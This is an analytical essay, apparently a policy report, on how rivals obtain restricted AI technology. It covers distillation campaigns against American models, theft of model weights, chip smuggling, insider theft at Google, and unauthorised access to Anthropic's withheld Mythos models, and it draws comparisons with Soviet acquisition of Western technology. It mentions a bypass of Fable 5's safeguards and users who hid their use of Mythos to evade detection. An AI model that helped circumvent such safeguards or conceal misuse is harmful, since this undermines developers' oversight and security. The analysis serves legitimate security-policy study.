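Sometimes the public learns only that a capability exists. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) went further, reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. A foreign service could conclude from this that the companies had something worth having, but not how it worked. The announcement was also clearly meant to support the companies' call for everyone to adopt stronger encryption, since people are slow to pay for protection against a danger they haven't been told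 about.

### Buying, imitating and stealing

A company that can send requests to a competitor's model can train its own model on the answers, without needing the competitor's weights. Researchers call this distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened development and reduced its cost. The companies were also getting around American developers' geographic restrictions, so their distillation resembled the trade diversion of the 1980s more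 than it resembled ordinary buying.

The agencies' claim is hard to check, but figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, make it plausible. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ computing operations to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times as high. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch's index of overall ability, 148 against 150. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Over six months, that accounts for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a nearly sevenfold difference. Distillation could explain some of the rest, as could Moonshot's own inventions, tuning the model to do well on public tests, or a bad estimate for GPT-5.

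Withholding a model closes this route, or narrows it to what a rival can obtain through the selected users. The rival can still use published research, other companies' models and theft.

Other companies' models can undo much of the effect of withholding one. AISI reported that in April 2026 two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview, but customers could use GPT-5.5 from 23 April, according to Epoch's records. OpenAI may have blocked the most dangerous uses of GPT-5.5, but a buyer Anthropic turned away could still find a model with a comparable jump in ability within weeks, much as Soviet buyers turned to other Western suppliers after an American refusal. Some security researchers complain that access limits leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can use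 open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

The Soviet case suggests that a restriction mostly changes how a buyer tries to get something it already wanted. Soviet engineers copied Western minicomputers they could legally buy. The same probably applies to AI, because rivals have good reasons to want the weights of models they can already use. With the weights, they can use a model without the developer watching or refusing requests, and can distil it without limit.

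Withholding can still make theft more attractive. Suppose a rival could match a model in four months by distilling it, but would need eight months using only its own research. Stealing the weights on the first day would save four months if the model were on sale and eight if it were withheld. These numbers are invented, but withholding increases the time saved by theft whenever distillation is faster than independent research. Releasing a public twin with some functions blocked, such as Fable, greatly reduces this effect because a rival can distil everything else.

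### Putting a stolen model to work

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give their holder "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run and adapt the model without paying for further research. Nothing Line X obtained worked like this. A ministry that received one memory tester still had to buy or build any more it needed, whereas a government with a model's weights could send copies the same day to every agency that wanted one.

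A model's weights, like a finished chip, reveal little about how they were made, but a thief can use them without knowing that. Soviet engineers had to learn how to make the chips themselves, because the samples their collectors brought home weren't enough to supply a missile programme.

A thief could not use a stolen model immediately without a data centre with suitable chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, so China could not offer a stolen frontier model to hundreds of millions of people without taking chips away from its own models. But some of the most worrying uses need much less computing power. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 potential flaws and cost $1.2 million, according to the Vanguard USA's summary of press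 reports. Any intelligence service could afford that price of about $1,300 per potential flaw.

The thief also needs software to run the model efficiently, and engineers who understand that software. A Chinese developer that already runs its own large models would have less trouble with this than the Soviets had with IBM's database program. But it would probably get less out of the model than the original developer, who has spent months learning how to set up tasks for it and connect it to other tools.

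Stealing a model's weights doesn't enable the thief to build the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and 5.2 in November. Someone who stole the September model would have been one version behind about two months later, and would have had to steal again or rely on their own research to keep up. Soviet chip makers had the same problem, but each generation of chips lasted years.

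### How far ahead a withheld model might be

Stealing a technology is worth more the longer the rival would otherwise take to catch up. The usual estimate of that delay comes from Epoch AI, which reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch measured the time since the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

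The word "significantly" makes the estimate generous to the open models. Every score has a margin of error, and Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. On scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

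A withheld model may be much more than four to six months ahead of open-weight rivals. Epoch can only rank models with enough public test results, and it warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models. Its four-month figure is therefore the gap between open-weight models and the best model outsiders could test. If a developer finished a model three months before outsiders could examine it, the model's lead over an open-weight rival would be seven months when the index first included it.

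Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve those scores. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from hosting, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside companies that may run the models badly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's own test, which is about assembling IKEA furniture.

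The four-month figure also comes from a period when rivals could query nearly all of the best models. If distillation helps them keep up, they should take longer to match a model they can't query. Nobody can measure this directly until rivals have had time to match a fully withheld model, and Mythos Preview is a poor test because GPT-5.5 went on sale soon after.

The estimate could also be too high. Epoch compares closed American models mainly with open Chinese ones, and Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released. There is little sign of this among the models they sell. Alibaba didn't release the weights of Qwen3-Max, but in Epoch's index it scored slightly below an open Qwen model from a few weeks earlier. However, Epoch can't evaluate unreleased models from either country.

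In October 2026, Epoch found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, the function that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict most. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Six to seven months before Epoch's October result was mid-March to mid-April, almost exactly when AISI recorded the jump by Mythos Preview. The best open model may therefore have been close to matching Mythos Preview, or it may have caught up only to the models just before the jump.

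### Head start against time to use

What a thief gains in time is roughly:

$$\text{time gained} = \text{head start} - \text{time to steal} - \text{time to put into use}$$

The head start is how long the thief would otherwise need to reach the same ability. The table leaves out the time the theft itself takes, which varies too much to estimate. The AI rows include a guess of two to eight weeks to get a stolen model working on new hardware, because RAND gives no estimate more specific than "immediate".

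| | Head start | Time to put into use | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet microelectronics, mid-1970s | 10 to 12 years | 5 to 10 years | 0 to 7 years |
| Soviet microelectronics, 1985 | 4 to 6 years | 5 to 10 years | None, or at most 1 year |
| General AI ability, early 2026 | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 8 weeks | About 2 to 5.5 months |
| AI cyber ability, autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 2 to 8 weeks | About 4 to 6.5 months |

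The Soviets kept at most about 60 percent of a long head start, and sometimes none of it, whereas someone who stole an AI model would keep between 50 and 90 percent of a short head start.

Subtracting the full five to ten years understates the Soviet gain, because much of that delay came from early design freezes, which would have delayed a Soviet invention just as much as a stolen one. Only the extra delay that comes from a technology being foreign should be deducted. With that correction, the F-18 radar papers still saved the five years of development that Soviet industry credited them with. The same correction applies to AI, because a security service would need time to fit any new model into its work, including one made at home, but it makes less difference there because the delay is already short.

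The time a theft takes matters much more for AI than it did for Cold War technology. When the West led by ten years, a Soviet order could stay open for two years and still bring in something useful. If a thief took four months to obtain a model with a six-month lead, only two months of the lead would remain, and putting the model to use would take up some of that time. A developer could therefore remove most of a theft's value by delaying it a few months, which Western security could rarely have done in the 1970s.

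A few months with a cyber model can still be enough to do serious damage, because finding and using a flaw can take only days. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A stolen method of breaking that encryption would let them read years of stored messages, even if everyone else discovered the method soon afterwards.

While only defenders have a restricted cyber model, they can use it to find and fix bugs, which makes the model less valuable to anyone who steals it later. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said each successive Claude model had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. If someone stole a model and used or published it during the lag, defenders would lose the remaining time. A stolen radar design lost value more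 slowly, because the Americans couldn't replace all their aircraft in a few months.

General abilities lose their value only slightly more slowly. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's own computer matched the best available models within a year. By then, a thief would have little that others couldn't download.

### China's own industry

American officials worry mainly about China, which is in a much better position than the Soviet Union was. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and a growing number stay there to work. A country that can match a model in half a year has less reason to run a risky operation to steal it than one ten years behind.

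This objection is right about demand, but China would also waste less of what it obtained than the Soviet Union did. The East German data showed that stolen information helped most in industries already close to the Western level, and China has the engineers, software and data centres that a stolen model needs.

China also has a shortage that resembles the Soviet one. 80,000 Hours argues that Chinese AI depends on American chips and that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. It wants readers to believe that the United States could safely slow down, so it has a reason to stress Chinese weakness. Even so, a chip shortage makes model weights more attractive to steal, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing and a thief can skip it. A Chinese laboratory that lacked the computing to train a model might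 well have enough to run it.

Distillation weakens the case for theft more than China's own talent does. It is cheap and carries little risk for the people who do it, and the American agencies think it is already central to how Chinese companies develop models. Soviet collectors likewise took far more open documents than secret ones. A company that wants a good commercial model a few months late has no obvious need to steal weights. A military or intelligence service might need to if it wanted a function that developers block for the public, because distilling Fable wouldn't reproduce abilities that don't appear in its outputs.

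Open-weight models may also be good enough for many attackers. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Anyone can download that model, and no American restriction affects it.

### Guarding one file

A developer can keep a model's weights in a few places, whereas in the 1970s and 1980s the West was trying to protect hundreds of contractors, dozens of universities and every exporter of advanced machinery. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five levels of security for protecting weights. The fifth could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Even the second keeps weights on servers and off laptops. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to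 a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

Developers haven't reached the upper levels. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither was fully at level 3 and that this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic had written in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the required level.

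Better protection would slow the companies down, because they would have to isolate systems from outside networks and limit what employees can see. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centres at the top level of protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running finished models, which RAND researchers think developers could build with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency work rather than general use.

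Those limits suit a withheld model better than one with millions of users. RAND's 2024 report considered how to protect weights during training, research and internal use, when the public can send requests, and when a customer runs the model on its own premises. A developer that withholds a model can avoid the exposure that comes from serving the public. Each new group of approved users brings back some of that exposure, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were adding users in November 2026.

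Western security could fail many times against Soviet collectors without any one failure mattering much. But a single theft of the file that holds a model's weights takes everything, and the developer can't recall the copy. If the thief published the file, everyone else would have it too. AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, and publication by a thief would have the same effect.

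A developer can't keep its know-how on one server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways that training methods and design ideas can leak, many of them through people rather than computers, and note that a brief conversation can convey some of the most valuable ideas. A rival needs enough chips, data and engineers to use stolen methods, but it can then use them for every later model. In this respect, the methods resemble the documents that Soviet designers wanted more than the weights do. Restricting who may use a model doesn't protect these methods, because the developer's staff need them every day to build the next one.

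## Who has tried to obtain restricted AI technology, and by which route

A developer's own employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI know-how. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files described Google's own AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The article lists no model weights among the files, but they held the kind of knowledge a company needs to train its own models.

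He apparently wanted the technology to advance his career. In 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Late in 2023 he applied to a Chinese government-backed programme for attracting technical talent.

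In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), federal judge Vince Chhabria dropped all seven espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that Beijing would benefit. Ding applied to the talent programme months after he had finished copying, which may be why the application wasn't enough to uphold those counts.

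Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding and William Bell, the Hughes Aircraft engineer, both copied their employers' papers over a long period. But Polish intelligence recruited and paid Bell, and nobody has shown in court that any government recruited Ding.

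### Copying models through their answers

Most public accusations concern distillation. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. In June Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign by people connected with Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the figures from both of Anthropic's accusations. The September figure comes from ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*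 (2026), which summarises another news site.

| Anthropic's accusation | Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million |

An exchange is one request and the model's answer. The two Alibaba figures may overlap, and the September one comes without dates.

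These figures come from Anthropic, the victim, and no court has tested them. Anthropic can count requests well because they arrive on systems it controls or monitors, but it is less able to know what the recipients did with the answers. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*) that the gains were "meaningful", but the company couldn't say precisely how large they were.

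In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named which American models each Chinese company had used. They list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but one of these is GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of R1 and V3, or the agencies may have merged separate lists. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to download. These discrepancies don't refute the main claim, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

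The Moonshot list includes Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of the restricted Mythos 5. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so Moonshot had at most three months to extract the data before the advisory appeared. If the claim is right, a Chinese developer quickly targeted the nearest available substitute for a withheld model. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September.

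The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. That is a much weaker claim than saying the government gave the orders, as the VPK did for Soviet collectors, and the agencies publish no evidence for it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

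A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless on 9 September and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson also said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. With this second argument, the spokesperson defended the practice without denying that the six companies engaged in it, so the dispute is partly about whether they did anything wrong. Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's letter, and the three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published its story.

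The charge of double standards is partly fair. American developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and several authors and publishers have sued them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from training on their models' answers.

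Distillation through false accounts resembles trade diversion, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Chinese companies also bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, which is closer to open collection because the original customers may have used the model legitimately. According to the ClawBeat summary, some accounts relied on stolen payment cards and access keys, which is theft, though only of access.

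Some users wanted a model's help and had no apparent interest in copying it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's statement is the clearest public claim that people working for a government exploited a leading American model, and Anthropic was selling access to that model at the time.

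### Smuggled chips

The chip cases are the closest modern equivalent to Richard Mueller's business. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which the government restricted because developers use them to train and run AI models. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

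Hsu pleaded guilty, so his case is better supported than any of the distillation claims. Like most of the known Soviet diverters, he was a private trader working for profit. On the day his case was announced, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Governments also relaxed COCOM limits in this way, so goods that were contraband one year could be licensed for export the next.

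### Attempts to reach Mythos

Within about two weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders was using it. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the story, describes them as members of a private Discord channel who look for information about unreleased AI models. They had started using the model on the day of the announcement, and backed up their claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

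The group that gained access to Claude Mythos had help from someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group avoided cybersecurity work and used the model for simple jobs such as building websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice. Bloomberg's source said they were mainly curious. Anthropic said it was investigating possible unauthorised access through a supplier and had found no sign of any effect on its own systems. As far as anyone has reported, the group could use the model but never had its weights.

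The same article describes a more conventional theft from Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ reportedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of it was personal information about job candidates. But Mercor also handles data for AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. It isn't clear whether the thieves got anything that would help a rival train a model.

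In April a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos during a meeting in Singapore, and the company refused, according to Ámbito's *China intentó acceder a un avanzado modelo de inteligencia artificial de Anthropic*. She made no formal request on behalf of the government, but American officials thought she probably had official backing. Her request fits the Soviet pattern of asking openly, though one conversation is weak evidence of a policy. In August *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing privately feared this American model, which it couldn't use.

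The most serious claim, that a China-linked group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, is also the least well supported. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company withdrew both models for everyone. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected such access. Semafor couldn't establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out.

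Other accounts of the order don't mention an intrusion. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic also believed the bypass had prompted the order. AsiaOne reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and elsewhere would gain use of the models. All these concerns could have contributed, since anyone who defeated Fable's safeguards would have had much of what Anthropic was reserving for Mythos users. But two weeks later, according to ChinaTechNews' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. It would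 have had little reason to do so if it knew of a Chinese intrusion, unless it thought the problem was solved or the evidence was poor.

### What the public cases leave out

| Who | Target | Availability | Route | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google's data-centre designs | Secret | Insider | Copied the files | Conviction, under appeal |
| Chinese AI companies | Answers from American models | On sale, but not to them | Mostly diversion | Large volumes, unknown benefit | Developers and US agencies; Beijing calls it groundless |
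| Chinese state-backed hackers | Use of Claude | On sale, but not in China | Deceptive use of the service | A few successful attacks | Anthropic |
| Hsu and Hao Global | Nvidia chips | Export-controlled | Diversion | Some exports | Guilty plea |
| Discord group | Use of Mythos Preview | Withheld | Insider's help | Used it for simple tasks | Press report with demonstration |
| Lapsus$ | Mercor's data | Private | Theft | About four terabytes | Press reports |
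| Think-tank representative | Use of Mythos | Withheld | Open request | Refused | Unnamed people who knew of the talks |
| China-linked group | Use of Mythos | Withheld | Unknown | Unconfirmed | One unnamed person |

Diversion is the most common route in the table, partly because it is easy to detect. A developer can notice thousands of accounts asking similar questions, and smuggled chips leave invoices and customs declarations. An insider who copies a file and stays in his job may never attract attention. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A developer or government that does find out has reasons to keep quiet while it investigates.

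The accusers are also nearly all American, and several have their own aims. Anthropic, for example, has called for government action against distillation, and it sent the senators its letter about Alibaba before a hearing on AI. Chinese companies may have complaints about American collection, but these sources don't include any.

None of these cases involves a government obtaining the weights of a withheld model. The closest evidence is the Financial Times report on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows only that a thief might have had an opportunity. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). OpenAI replied that it had several layers of protection (Newsit, *OpenAI και Anthropic*). But Anthropic had conceded the weakness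 in August. The dispute is therefore about how vulnerable the companies are, and neither side has reported a theft.

The lack of any public report that a government has stolen a withheld AI model is reassuring only to the extent that the public would probably have heard of a theft. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that a government had stolen such a model, and a 25 percent chance that a theft would have become public by now. The lack of a report should lower their estimate that a theft had happened only to about 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little the lack of a report proves about something that usually stays secret. Line X, for example, worked for a decade before Vetrov exposed it.

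### Whether attempts rose after Anthropic withheld Mythos

At first sight, attempts to obtain restricted AI technology increased after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in early April. The Alibaba campaign began on 22 April and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days, making it about 1.7 times as large as the three campaigns from February combined. In its letter, Anthropic connected the campaign to the withheld model, arguing that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

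But the campaigns were already growing before April, according to Anthropic's February account. The company may also have become better at detecting them. It didn't date the February campaigns, saying only that they lasted from weeks to months, so outsiders can't compare the daily rates. According to the September summary, Alibaba was after the step-by-step reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two models that Anthropic was selling. Alibaba may have wanted these models as a substitute for Mythos, or simply because they were among the best it could reach.

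A larger American lead could also explain an increase, because it makes copying more worthwhile whether or not the developer sells the model. Ámbito reports that officials had long estimated the lead at about six months, and that some in the government and the industry thought Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had stretched it to nine months or more. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5, which was on general sale.

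The Discord group is the only case in which withholding a model probably made it more attractive, because the group's members look for unreleased models as a hobby. Their behavior is weak evidence of what a ministry or an intelligence service wants, though they did gain access to Mythos within a day.

The companies hold better data. Anthropic could publish how many fraudulent accounts it found each week, which models their users requested, and any changes in how it looked for such accounts. The June order would make a useful test because Anthropic withdrew two models suddenly and for reasons unrelated to customer demand. If fraudulent requests for its remaining models jumped that week, buyers were switching to whatever they could still get. If attempts to break into Anthropic's own systems also rose, and stayed high after access resumed, that would suggest that withholding had made theft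 more attractive.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would also help test whether withholding a model attracts thieves, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale in the same month that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. If it does, attempts to steal weights should have risen more at Anthropic. Both companies would have to count attempts in the same way, and either might fail to detect an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights.

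Even that would not show what the people giving the orders intended. Historians can study this for a few Soviet requirements because parts of the orders are public. A dated Chinese list of the same kind would show whether anyone asked for Mythos before Anthropic restricted it, and whether they wanted its weights or only its answers.
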